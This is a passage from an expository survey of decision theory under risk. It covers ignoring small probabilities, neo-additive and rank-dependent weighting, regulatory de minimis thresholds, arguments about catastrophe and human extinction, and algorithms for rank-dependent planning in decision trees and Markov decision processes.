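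With B, the chance of losing the million is only 1%, so an agent that cuts the tails without a jump ignores it and values its position at $1,000. With A, it has a 2% chance of getting nothing and values its position at about $990. It therefore prefers the mixture with B, and would pay up to $10 to prevent itself from later exchanging B for A. It would pay the same however large the possible loss from B, even if it were a trillion dollars.

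This is the independence pump, but the usual defence, keeping to a plan, is much less attractive here. To keep its gamble, the example agent turned down a sure sum that it only slightly preferred. This agent would have to take an even chance of losing a million dollars when it could avoid any loss. Kosonen thinks that no reasonable theory allows this, even for someone who keeps to plans. Ignoring later choices doesn't protect this agent either.

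She adds that the agent would willingly commit to B before knowing whether it would face the choice. As she acknowledges, a defender can reply that calling this irrational only repeats the objection to the original preference. That reply is fair, but the original preference is bad enough on its own, because the agent accepts a 1% chance of losing any amount, however large, in return for an extra 1% chance of $1,000.

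### A million small risks

Suppose t is one in a million for each decision, and an operator makes a million independent decisions, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. The operator ignores the disaster every time, so any benefit is enough to justify the risk. The chance of no disaster across all the decisions is (1 − 0.0000009)^1,000,000, or about 0.41, so the chance of at least one is about 59%.

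If each risky choice saves $1 and each disaster costs $10 million, the operator saves $1 million and causes $9 million of damage on average. An expected-value maximiser would refuse every time, because each choice saves $1 but causes $9 of damage on average. The example agent would refuse too, but it would also pay just over $1 million per decision to remove the risk, or about $1 trillion in all.

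The same thing can happen when different people make the decisions. In one of Kosonen's cases, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air over a crowd. Everyone enjoys a moment of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, so anyone who ignores small chances has reason to welcome the shot. Yet the bullet will probably hit someone. In another case, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. If every crew ignores its chance of success and doesn't launch, to save the small cost, the asteroid hits, although the crews together would almost certainly have stopped it.

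### What counts as one policy

Yoaav Isaacs raises a related objection, and Smith and Monton reply that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The operator would then apply t to the policy of taking the risk a million times. The chance of disaster under this policy is 59%, far above t, and tail-cutting values the policy almost exactly as expected utility does. The reply solves the problem, provided that something determines which choices belong to the policy.

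Similarity alone doesn't seem to settle which decisions should be counted together. Two of the operator's decisions carry a combined risk of 1.8 in a million, which is above the threshold t, and a risk of one in a billion passes t after about a thousand decisions. An operator can keep a risk below t by counting each day or site separately, and a critic can raise it above t by counting whole industries or centuries together. The person making the decisions often has an interest in counting few of them together.

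Applying the rule to everything the agent will ever do, taken together, would remove that freedom but keep most of the protection against muggers. If each mugger presents a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, the combined chance stays below one in a million unless the agent meets about a billion independent muggers. In the version without a jump, t then works as a lifetime allowance. The agent ignores the first one-in-a-million chance of disaster and counts anything beyond it almost in full. This looks like the best form of the rule, but the agent has to forecast a lifetime of decisions and remember how much of the allowance it has used.

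It also leaves out what other people do. Kosonen conservatively estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe this century by one in 100,000, so a $10,000 donation would lower it by one in 10 billion. If t is one in a million, the effect of the full $1 billion is large enough to count, but the effect of the donation is ignored. Kosonen proposes asking whether everyone in a similar position could together make a non-negligible difference. One drawback is that a crew's reason to launch then depends on whether other crews exist, even if it can't influence them. If there were only one defence system, with the same tiny chance of success, the proposal implies that its crew should do nothing.

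A reader commenting on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, objects that a donor doesn't control what the others do, so the collective probability isn't the probability of anything the donor can choose. The objection seems right for someone who judges each act by its own consequences. Such a person could avoid the objection by not ignoring small probabilities, since under expected utility each crew has a reason to launch if the cost is low enough.

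### Negligible risks in regulation

Jakob Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle, wanted magistrates to set how much probability counts as certainty, perhaps 99% or 99.9%, so that judges would have a fixed standard. Safety regulators now set similar thresholds, often under the name *de minimis* risk. In the 1970s, when the US Food and Drug Administration was deciding how much of a carcinogenic animal drug could remain in meat, it first proposed to treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million as negligible, then settled on one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an individual risk of death of one in a million per year as broadly acceptable.

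These levels apply to a person's exposure over a year or a lifetime, so a company can't escape them by dividing its activities into smaller decisions. But they still allow risks to add up across people. If 300 million people each have a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from the same residue, about 300 of them will get cancer from it. Regulators don't have to give these cases zero weight. The British regulator uses its level mainly to decide how closely to look at a risk, and still expects companies to take reasonable precautions below that level.

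Aviation deals with splitting more directly. When American regulators set standards for the systems on large aircraft, they began with a total of one catastrophic accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They made the rough assumption that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Risk still accumulates over flight hours, so a fleet flying 50 million hours a year at the limit would have about five such accidents a year. But the regulators derived the limit for each failure from a chosen total, whereas the operator with a million decisions set a limit for each decision without considering the total.

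Razdan would leave severe but very unlikely dangers, such as a nuclear meltdown, to specialised safety analyses with their own thresholds. This is sensible, but analysts can only add up the risks they know about. If an automated agent discards every chance below its threshold before recording it, the analysts cannot tell that it has taken the same small risk a million times.

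## Catastrophic outcomes, certainty and background risk

An agent with a jump at one gives the worst possible outcome a weight of at least b, however unlikely it is, whereas a threshold rule ignores sufficiently unlikely disasters. The resulting advice about a catastrophe depends mainly on whether the agent can rule it out completely.

### The price of certainty

Suppose the example agent has a chance q of losing 1,000,000 and otherwise loses nothing. It values this position at −100,000 − 850,000q. The 100,000 comes from the jump and is the same for every q above zero. The table shows what the agent would pay to reduce the risk.

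| Change in the chance of losing 1,000,000 | Example agent pays | Expected-value maximiser pays |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | 85,000 | 100,000 |
| From 2% to 1% | 8,500 | 10,000 |
| From one in a billion to zero | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The agent pays slightly less than an expected-value maximiser for ordinary safety improvements and 100 million times as much for the last billionth.

This diverts effort from large risks to small ones. Suppose an operator with the example agent's preferences runs two plants, and an accident at either would cost 1,000,000. The chances of an accident are independent, 20% at the first plant and one in a billion at the second. The operator can either halve the risk at the first plant or eliminate the risk at the second, but not both. It values its position at −370,000 if it does neither, −285,000 if it halves the larger risk and −270,000 if it eliminates the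 smaller one. It therefore eliminates the smaller risk, because that reduces the worst possible total from two accidents to one. This prevents 0.001 of damage on average, whereas halving the larger risk would prevent 100,000. Eliminating any such hazard, however remote, is worth more to the operator than cutting the risk at the first plant by 11 percentage points.

A company that eliminates a hazard, rather than just reducing it, can stop monitoring it, insuring against it and training people to deal with it. But these savings are ordinary outcomes that an expected-utility maximiser also counts, so they don't justify an extra 100,000 for certainty itself.

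It is also hard to know when a risk has gone. An inspector who persuades the operator that a one-in-a-billion accident is in fact impossible raises the value of its position by 100,000 without changing anything at the plant. Evidence rarely distinguishes an impossible accident from one that happens once in a billion years. (A later section deals with estimating rare disasters from data.)

### Threats

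Anyone who can make a terrible loss seem even slightly possible can also exploit this price. If the threatened loss is L, the example agent will pay up to 0.10 × L to rule it out, plus a small amount that depends on the probability. An expected-value maximiser will pay only up to the probability times L. If both think the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, a threatened loss of 1,000,000 is enough to extract 100,000 from the example agent, but extracting the same sum from the expected-value maximiser would take a threatened loss of 100 trillion.

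The expected-value maximiser is therefore also open to exploitation if threats can grow without limit, as in Pascal's mugging. Scepticism that grows as fast as the threats would protect it. Bounded utility would too, because the most it would pay would then shrink towards zero as the threat's probability did.

Neither defence protects the example agent as well. Scepticism helps only if the agent completely disbelieves the threat. A bound on losses limits each payment but doesn't make it small. If the agent can't lose more than it owns, it will pay up to 10% of its wealth to avert a threat to take everything, however implausible the threat. After paying that share seven times, it has less than half its wealth left.

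For the threat to work, the agent must believe that paying makes the loss impossible. If it thinks there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the threatener will take the money and cause the loss anyway, paying only lowers the probability of the worst outcome without eliminating it, and that reduction is worth less than 0.001 here. The agent therefore has to trust the threatener's promise completely while hardly believing his threat. An agent that thinks carefully about what could happen will seldom do both, but one that considers only the outcomes someone has mentioned to it might.

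### When every option can end in disaster

Webb and Zank pointed out that when two lotteries have the same best and worst outcomes, the extra weights on those outcomes cancel, so the lottery with the higher expected utility is preferred. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, because many of them are possible whatever we do.

The example agent prefers a sure 99 to a 99.99% chance of 100, which it values at 89.99. Suppose that a catastrophe may leave it with nothing, whichever option it chooses.

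| Chance of the catastrophe | Value of the 99 | Value of the chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 99 | 89.99 |
| One in a trillion | 89.10 | 89.99 |
| 1% | 88.26 | 89.14 |

An unavoidable one-in-a-trillion danger is enough to reverse the choice. Either option could now yield nothing, so neither guarantees a payoff, and the agent takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

Nobody can reduce their chance of dying this year to zero, for example, so someone with the example agent's weights has no reason to pay extra to eliminate one cause of death among many. If the agent regards death as a loss of 1,000,000 and already has a 1% chance of dying, it pays about 0.001 to remove a further one-in-a-billion chance, which is close to what an expected-value maximiser would pay. The case of the two plants is different because two accidents are worse than one.

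The jump then matters only through which outcomes are listed for each option. People assessing a new technology usually ask what could go terribly wrong with it, but they may not ask the same about carrying on as before. If they list a disaster only for the new option, an agent with a jump at one subtracts the full b times the loss from that option's value. If they also list an equally bad disaster for the old option, even at one in a trillion, the jump lowers both values equally. Two advisers who agree on every probability to six decimal places could therefore give opposite advice because only one of them listed a disaster for the old option.

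### Background risks that add up

The catastrophe in the table replaced whatever the agent would otherwise have had. Most background risks, such as a change in house prices, add to or subtract from what the agent has. For an agent whose utility equals money, these additive risks don't reduce the price of certainty.

Suppose the example agent will also win or lose 50 on an independent coin toss. It then values the sure 99 at 96.50 and the 99.99% chance of 100 at 87.49. The toss lowers both values by 2.50, so the difference between them is unchanged. As with the raffle ticket and the insurance policy, the agent values a combination of independent risks at the sum of their separate values, so the toss changes the value of every option by the same amount.

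Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, identify all the rules with this property. They consider ways of giving each bounded gamble a single number that respect dominance, give a sure amount its own value, and give the sum of two independent gambles the sum of their values. One family of examples comes from expected-utility maximisers whose attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on their wealth. Such a person values a gamble X at

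K(X) = (1/s) × ln E[exp(sX)],

where E stands for the average and s measures the taste for risk. Negative values of s describe people who avoid risk and positive values people who seek it. As s approaches zero, K(X) approaches the average outcome. As s falls or rises without limit, it approaches the worst or the best outcome. Mu and colleagues prove that every rule with the three properties is a weighted average of these valuations. The example agent's rule puts 85% of the weight on the average, 10% on the worst outcome and 5% on the best.

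Their proof uses the fact that background risk can create dominance. Let X pay 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing, and let Y be equally likely to pay any amount from −0.6 to 0.4. Neither dominates the other, because X is better on average but has a slightly lower chance of paying more than zero. If we add to both an independent coin toss that wins or loses 0.2, X with the toss dominates Y with the toss. Any rule that respects dominance and adds up over independent gambles must then rank X above Y. Mu and colleagues show that some bounded background risk has this effect whenever X has a higher K than Y for every s, including the two extremes.

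The theorem implies that when utility equals money, neo-additive rules, including limiting cases such as maximin, are the only rank-dependent rules that no independent, bounded background risk can affect. This is because doubling all the outcomes of a gamble then doubles its rank-dependent value, and a weighted average of the K's has this property only if all the weight is on the mean, the worst outcome and the best. With w(p) = p² or an inverse-S curve, an agent would have to know its other risks before it could value a new one.

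This is useful in organisations where different people make separate decisions. Mu and colleagues imagine a bank in which a trader chooses between futures contracts while an administrator chooses an insurance policy for the building. They ask when two such uncoordinated choices can leave the bank with a worse combined result than it could have had. Under mild conditions, this can be ruled out only if both people follow the same rule and that rule is one of Mu and colleagues' weighted averages. Two agents with the example agent's weights would meet this condition.

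Mixing decision rules causes trouble, even if each would be safe alone. Suppose one department uses the example agent's weights and another maximises expected value. The first turns down an even chance of gaining 102 or losing 98, which it values at −3. The second accepts an even chance of gaining 101 or losing 99. If each had made the opposite choice, the organisation would have been better off by 1 whether it won or lost.

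*Monotone Additive Statistics* covers outcomes measured on one scale, and *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) extends the result to outcomes with several dimensions. The rules that independent background risk does not affect are again mixtures of the K's, with each K applied after the dimensions are converted into one using a set of positive prices.

### Large background risks and floors

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020), seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. It shows that with enough background risk, accepting a favourable bet dominates rejecting it. Every rule that respects dominance, including every rank-dependent rule that can value the risks involved, must then accept the bet.

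Suppose someone whose wealth is already uncertain is offered an even chance of gaining $11 or losing $10. Accepting the bet is dominant if it doesn't raise the chance of ending up below any given level of wealth. The loss takes the person below a level if their wealth would otherwise have been up to $10 above it, and the gain takes them over it if their wealth would have been up to $11 below. If wealth is about equally likely to fall just above and just below the level, the gain helps slightly more often than the loss hurts. But among very bad outcomes, probabilities may shrink so quickly that wealth is much more likely to fall just above a level than just below it, and the loss can then hurt more often than the gain helps. The theorem therefore requires the probability of larger and larger losses to fall no faster than exponentially, and at a slow enough rate for the bet in question.

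The table gives standard deviations of background wealth large enough to make an even-chance bet dominant. The Laplace and logistic distributions have exponential tails. A normal distribution has thinner tails, so the figures in its column are for an average wealth of $100,000 and a floor of zero, below which creditors bear the loss.

| Gain or loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
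| $11 or $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 or $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $1,100 or $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

Many people bear risks of this size. Someone with $100,000 in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet in an earlier survey that Mu and colleagues cite, 71% of a bank's wealthy clients turned down a hypothetical bet with an even chance of gaining $550 or losing $500. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse such bets either violate dominance or judge the bets apart from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. Much less background risk than the table shows may be enough for a particular rule. Under cumulative prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, for example, a standard deviation of $62 or less is enough for the smallest bet.

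The example agent values the $11 bet at −0.025, so it turns the bet down. By the earlier argument, it also turns the bet down when it faces any bounded independent background risk. The two results are consistent because the distributions in the first two columns have no worst outcome. Neo-additive weighting gives no value for such a distribution, since the formula multiplies b by an infinite loss and a by an infinite gain.

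Suppose we cut off the Laplace distribution in the first row at a loss of $10,000 and a gain of $10,000. The agent now has a worst outcome, and accepting the bet would move it from −$10,000 to −$10,010. The chance of that outcome is less than one in 10^39, but the agent still subtracts $1 from the bet's value because of it. The jump therefore leads the agent to refuse a bet that is favourable at practically every level of wealth, because the bet makes the worst possible outcome $10 worse.

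A floor has the same effect as an unavoidable catastrophe. If bankruptcy law writes off losses beyond $10,000, the worst outcome is −$10,000 with or without the bet, so its extra weight cancels and the agent accepts. Mu and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions on utility and wealth, someone with a floor and diminishing marginal utility still turns down sufficiently small unfavourable bets, so the floor doesn't simply make people reckless by passing their losses to others.

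The same theorem applies to a small chance of disaster. Suppose someone can gain 1 by accepting a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000,000. If their wealth already has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of about 155,000, accepting is dominant. Without background risk, the example agent would want about 100,000 to accept the same chance of loss. But the theorem requires the loss to add to the person's other losses, and it is much less clear that death or the end of a civilisation does.

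### Chichilnisky's axioms

Some economists think that a catastrophe should get more weight than its probability. In *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, Chichilnisky (2000) is concerned with global environmental risks, which are often unlikely but irreversible. She criticises the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for being insensitive to low-probability events and proposes axioms that require sensitivity to both rare and frequent events.

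"Insensitive" is a technical term here, meaning that if one option is better than another, there is some probability so low that changing what happens in an event less likely than that can't reverse the preference. Expected utility has this property, which is a form of continuity, when utility is bounded. An expected-utility maximiser still counts every rare disaster in proportion to its probability, so the term can mislead.

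Chichilnisky's axioms lead to a criterion with two parts:

value = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × a response to extreme events,

with λ strictly between 0 and 1. The second part uses a measure that can give a fixed weight to a sequence of events even as they shrink towards nothing. Ordinary probabilities can't do this. Because λ is above zero, frequent events count too, which excludes a criterion that looks only at extremes.

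### A billion pills

The best-known evidence for this criterion comes from a hypothetical choice. In *Valuing life*, Chanel and Chichilnisky (2013) object to expected utility theory's method of inferring the value of life from the small risks of death that people accept for money. In a 1998 survey, about half the subjects refused an imagined offer of $220,000 to swallow one pill from a pile of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly.

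If utility equals money, someone who refuses $220,000 to take a one-in-a-billion risk of death must value their life at more than $220 trillion. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, compare this with the usual estimates of $1.7 million to $7 million and ask whether diminishing marginal utility could explain the gap. They find utility functions that make refusal consistent with ordinary values of life. Under one of these, a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth only about $110, which seems far too cautious. Under a second type, exponential utility, the toss is worth almost $150. But with the parameter they use for that test, someone would never pay more than about $69,000 for an even chance of a prize, however large.

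No utility function explains why some subjects said they would refuse however large the pile was. As the chance of death approaches zero, the expected utility of taking a pill approaches the utility of being alive and $220,000 richer, so an expected-utility maximiser accepts once the pile is large enough.

Blasco and Chichilnisky show that, under the two-part criterion, a subject can refuse the offer however small the chance of death. Suppose a subject values their life at l = $3 million and gets r = $220,000 whether or not they survive. If the part of the criterion that responds to extreme events puts all its weight on the deadly pill, the offer is worth λ(l + r − pl) + (1 − λ)r, where p is the chance of death. As p falls to zero, this approaches λl + r. The subject refuses at every probability if λl + r is less than l, which happens when λ is below about 0.927.

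In this example the formula is the same as neo-additive weighting with a = 0 and b = 1 − λ. An agent whose weighting function jumps by more than r/l, or about 0.073, at probability one therefore refuses at any odds. The example agent also refuses. It would take the pill for a little over $300,000, and would ask for only about $2.55 more if the pile held a million pills instead of a billion.

The two theories differ in where they put the extra weight. A rank-dependent agent puts it on whichever outcome is worst. Chichilnisky's criterion attaches it to particular events, and Blasco and Chichilnisky choose a measure that places it on the deadly pill. If that pill brought great happiness instead of death, it would get the same extra weight. With λ = 0.9, a subject would choose exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who thought they had a 10% chance of getting that pill. This looks more like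 a mistaken belief than an attitude to risk, and Buchak tried to exclude that interpretation for Bob.

A jump also does not easily explain the refusals, because the subjects might have died that day from some other cause, whether or not they took a pill. Even the example agent would have accepted the money if it had taken this risk into account. The explanation therefore works only if people ignore ordinary dangers when they think about the pill, which is another case of narrow framing. There are also simpler explanations. Subjects may have doubted that only one pill was deadly, or felt that nobody should gamble with their life for money, and they gave up nothing by refusing an imaginary payment.

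Chanel and Chichilnisky describe their criterion as combining expected utility with extreme responses, and say that it seems more consistent with what people do. That is a fair description of the survey, but it doesn't show that people who refuse at any odds are choosing well.

### Pettigrew on human extinction

In 2022, Richard Pettigrew used rank-dependent weights to argue that a moderately risk-averse person who wants to maximise total human happiness should prefer hastening human extinction to preventing it. He was criticising longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter most. He didn't recommend acting on the conclusion, and said he was unsure what to make of it.

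In his model, humanity has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of an extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A mediocre long future or a good short one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| A billion years of misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or raise it by the same amount by funding a painless end to humanity. Either way, the probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. Preventing extinction therefore makes both the best and the worst future more likely. The next table shows how the effects of prevention add up, in millions of happy life-years.

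| Effect of preventing extinction | Expected utility | w(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More chance of a billion happy years | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| More chance of the middling future | +1 | +1.5 |
| More chance of a billion years of misery | −10 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 |

With p^1.5, w is almost flat near zero, so a slight increase in the chance of the unlikely best future gets about one two-hundredth of its normal weight. Near one, w is steep, so an increase in the chance of misery gets one and a half times its normal weight. These weights change the sign of the total, so hastening extinction ranks higher. This does not require unusual caution, as someone with this function would swap an even chance of 100 for a sure 36. Any exponent above about 1.41 gives the same ranking.

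The example agent disagrees, although it puts far more weight on the worst outcome. Both the happiest and the most miserable future remain possible whatever the donor does, so their extra weights cancel, and the agent follows expected utility and prevents extinction. Pettigrew's result comes from how the weighting function curves between zero and one, and a jump at one would not produce it.

The agent's answer changes if someone can make extinction certain. It values the present prospect at about −5 × 10^17, because the extra weight on the worst future is twice the extra weight on the best. It would therefore prefer certain extinction, however unlikely the miserable future was. Here too, the agent's choice depends heavily on whether an option removes an outcome completely or only makes it less likely.

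Pettigrew checks his conclusion against several changes to the model. It holds for any initial probability of extinction and for larger or smaller effects of the donation. Counting animals and other sentient beings doesn't change it, because they could suffer in the miserable future too. Giving value to art, science and other achievements in the happy future might change it, because the miserable future would contain nothing equally bad to match them. With an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses if these achievements make the happy future about three times as good. With an exponent of 1.6, they have to make it about nine times as good.

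The conclusion is more sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. With an exponent of 1.5, prevention is the better option if that probability is below about one in 24 million instead of one in 10 million. If it is one in a billion, prevention is better for every exponent anyone is likely to defend, because the middling future alone then outweighs the misery. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of 100, so the model shows what risk aversion could imply but gives little reason to think it does imply this. Expected utility is subject to the same uncertainty, but in this model only a much larger error would change its recommendation.

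### Whose attitude to risk counts

So far, the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a principle about choosing for others. Buchak had proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, an acquaintance might have either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle very painful, while ice would leave moderate pain from a spasm and mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. By her estimate, a reasonable person can give the worse half of the possibilities up to about five times as much weight as the better half. For a power function, this means an exponent of up to about 2.6, well above the 1.41 that Pettigrew's conclusion needs.

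Pettigrew thinks this principle is too strict, because it lets a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious decide the matter. He would average the attitudes of everyone affected and give the cautious ones extra weight when somebody might be harmed. He imagines a leader roped to seven other climbers. She can't consult them before a dangerous stretch. Although five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, he thinks she should turn back. On his view, even a donor who isn't risk-averse should choose as a risk-averse person would, because most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too.

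Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for other people's attitudes doesn't support this procedure. Pettigrew first adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies a shared weighting function to the totals. Suppose two people, both with w(p) = p², can either have a welfare of 5 each for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The total is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, so Pettigrew's procedure favours the toss. But each person values the toss at only 2.75 and would rather have the 5. Overruling both of them seems hard to reconcile with respect for their attitudes to risk.

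We could instead add up what each option is worth to each person. This respects their attitudes, but it leads us to choose the option that is certain to have lower total welfare. Pettigrew is addressing total utilitarians, who can't accept that. Mogensen extends the point to other forms of consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters, by giving two people prizes from the Allais choices. The prizes can be arranged so that both people prefer the same option, even though the two options differ at most in who gets what, and not in the overall distribution of welfare, however the draw turns out.

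Pettigrew anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that anyone who maximises total welfare must sometimes go against what everybody wants, whichever decision theory they use. Mogensen accepts this but says it doesn't answer the objection, because although a total utilitarian may have good reasons to overrule people, respect for their attitudes to risk can't be one of them.

Adding up the values for each person also fails when different people exist in different futures. Someone who is never born in one of the futures has no level of welfare there, so the rank-dependent formula lacks a value it needs. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids the problem but leaves out nearly everyone in the distant future. Mogensen also tests a method that first values each possible population and then applies the weights to those values. In his example, adding a person with a life worth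 living to one of three equally likely futures lowers the overall value from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because the extra person makes two futures contain the same people, so the method treats them as one event, and combining outcomes changes a rank-dependent value.

These objections seem to defeat the claim that everyone should choose cautiously on behalf of future people. They don't defeat Pettigrew's narrower argument, which concerns a total utilitarian who applies her own weights. Such a utilitarian could dispute the probability of the miserable future, or use expected utility for moral decisions even if she weights outcomes by rank in her private life. She could also take the conclusion as evidence against convex weighting functions. Pettigrew answers this last suggestion by pointing out that expected utility also gives strange advice about vast futures. He is right, but advice to neglect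 the present is easier to accept than advice to end the human race.

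## Computing rank-dependent choices in planning and learning systems

So far the agent has chosen between a few lotteries laid out in advance. A program that steers a robot or runs an industrial plant faces a long series of decisions with chance events in between, and must find a good plan among a vast number. Expected-utility maximisers can do this efficiently, but their method generally fails for agents that weight outcomes by rank.

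### Solving the last choice first

The efficient method is backward induction. The planner draws the decisions and chance events as a tree, finds the best option at each of the last decisions, and records its value. The planner then moves back one stage, treats each solved decision as a prize with that value, and repeats the process until reaching the start. Computer scientists call this *dynamic programming*, and call the formula that links each decision's value to the values after it a *Bellman equation*.

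Suppose an agent chooses between two options five times, and a coin toss follows each choice. The decision tree contains 341 decisions, so backward induction takes 341 comparisons. But a complete plan specifies a choice after every possible sequence of tosses, and there are more than two billion such plans.

The shortcut relies on the independence axiom, which guarantees that the best option at a late decision is also the best one to include in any larger plan. Without the axiom the shortcut can fail, as it does in the earlier choice between A (a sure 100) and B (115 with probability 0.95), which the example agent faces only if a coin lands heads. After heads the agent prefers A, so backward induction selects A and produces a plan worth 47.5. It misses the plan of taking B, worth 52.2, because it leaves out what the agent would have received after tails, which affects which option is best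 after heads.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013), a 1998 conference paper, traces the failure to a missing condition. Backward induction finds the best plan if the agent's choices satisfy both *dynamic consistency* and *separability*. Dynamic consistency means that at every later decision the agent still wants to continue with its original best plan. Separability means that the best choice in one part of the tree doesn't depend on the rest. An agent that applies the same rank-dependent rule afresh at each decision satisfies only separability. A resolute agent, or one that keeps counting past risks as Machina recommends, is dynamically consistent and so avoids the money pumps, but it violates separability and so can't rely on backward induction.

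### Searching over whole plans

One alternative is to evaluate complete plans from the start and keep the best. *Décision séquentielle dans l'incertain* (Jeantet, 2008) reports that finding the best rank-dependent plan in a decision tree is NP-hard, so any method that always finds it will probably take impractically long on some large trees.

His program saves time by discarding many plans at once. It fixes the first few decisions, calculates an upper bound on the value of any completion, and discards them all if the bound is below the value of the best complete plan found so far. The bound is the value of a lottery that stochastically dominates every completion. After heads, for example, the best available chance of getting at least 100 is 1, from A, and the best chance of getting 115 is 0.95, from B. A lottery that pays 115 with probability 0.95 and otherwise 100 dominates both. Before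 the toss, this lottery is worth 54.3 to the example agent, so if the agent could have a sure 55 instead of the toss, the program can reject the toss without comparing A and B.

Jeantet tried the search on the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where a contestant can answer, quit or use a lifeline. The search took less than a second on a simple model with 14,400 decisions. When the questions depended on one another, the tree grew to 75 million decisions, and the search took about 50 minutes with a convex weighting function and 67 with a concave one, on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

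*Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* adds a faster method for risk-seeking agents. If their plans may include random choices, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. This fits the concave shape of w, which makes a random mixture of two plans worth at least the average of their values. A search that keeps improving the plan therefore can't stop at a plan worse than the best one.

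Neo-additive weighting also makes planning easier, because a plan's value depends only on its best outcome, worst outcome and expected utility. The planner can choose a floor and delete every option that might lead below it. It can then use backward induction to find the highest expected utility among plans that leave some chance of a chosen top outcome. At each decision, it stores the highest expected utility among plans that preserve that chance and the highest among all remaining plans. Repeating this for every floor and top outcome gives the best deterministic plan. With 20 possible outcomes, this takes at most 400 rounds, however many plans there are. The computational difficulty therefore comes from curvature in w between the ends, not from the jumps.

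All these searches guarantee a plan with the highest value at the start, but the agent may not carry it out. The example agent plans to take B after heads, but prefers A once heads comes up. A program that stores and executes its plan will take B, while one that recalculates the best plan after every event, as many control systems do, will switch to A.

### Compromises between earlier and later decisions

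Jaffray treats the agent at each decision as a separate self and asks how much the later selves must give up to avoid a dominated plan. The weakest rule has each self reject only options that belong to no undominated plan. To find undominated plans, the planner tries many sets of positive weights on the possible events and maximises the weighted sum of gains for each set, which ordinary backward induction can do. The rule is enough to stop the agent from falling for a money pump or paying to avoid information. But Jaffray gives an example in which pieces of different undominated plans still combine into a dominated one. His second procedure works back from the last decisions and keeps only pieces that fit together into an undominated plan.

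*Dynamic decision making without expected utility* (2006) develops a planning method for rank-dependent utility. The method requires the decision tree, the probabilities, the utility function and the probability weighting function w. It uses linear programming to identify plans that no other plan stochastically dominates, then selects one that compromises between the agent's preferences at different decisions. The selected plan may not have the highest value at the start. The extra computation was manageable in a simulation.

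This approach rules out paying the trader 3 to cancel a free exchange of B for A, because that plan is dominated. The agent may still end up with either A or B after heads.

The later selves may not be willing to cooperate without limit, so Jaffray also considers selves that accept a plan only if its value to them is within a fixed tolerance of the best they could otherwise secure. Keeping B after heads gives the example agent 1.4 less than that best, so the agent can plan to take B if the tolerance is 2 but not if it is 1. In larger trees, every undominated plan may be unacceptable to some self, and the procedure then fails.

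Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard (2021), in *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, which dates from 2012, use minimax regret to weigh a plan's value at the start against the incentive to abandon it later. In the example, planning to take A loses 4.7 at the start, and planning to take B leaves a later self 1.4 short of what it could have. Minimax regret selects the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is B. The approach reduces the temptation to deviate but does not remove it.

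### Markov decision processes and random choices

A tree lists every history separately, so it becomes too large for a system that runs for thousands of steps. A *Markov decision process* is more compact because the system can return to the same state many times. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of moving to each state after each action.

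*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the first deterministic algorithm for finding the best plan in a Markov decision process under cumulative prospect theory, when each run earns the reward attached to the first target state it reaches. The user supplies the process, the utility and weighting functions, and the required precision. The algorithm represents every outcome distribution that a plan could produce, then looks for the one with the highest value. Suppose one action reaches the first of two goals with probability 0.8, another reaches the second goal with probability 0.8, and a third reaches each with probability 0.5. Choosing at random between these actions gives every distribution in between, so a few corner points describe the whole set.

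The algorithm stops once it is within any chosen distance of the best possible value, whereas earlier learning methods only approached the answer in the limit. Its running time may grow exponentially with the size of the process, but it stays manageable if certain features of the problem are small. Brihaye and his co-authors illustrate the model with two coupons, each good for either a safe bet on 20 euros or a riskier bet with a higher average. Taking the risky bet both times is best under expected value, but taking one bet of each kind is best under cumulative prospect theory with standard parameters.

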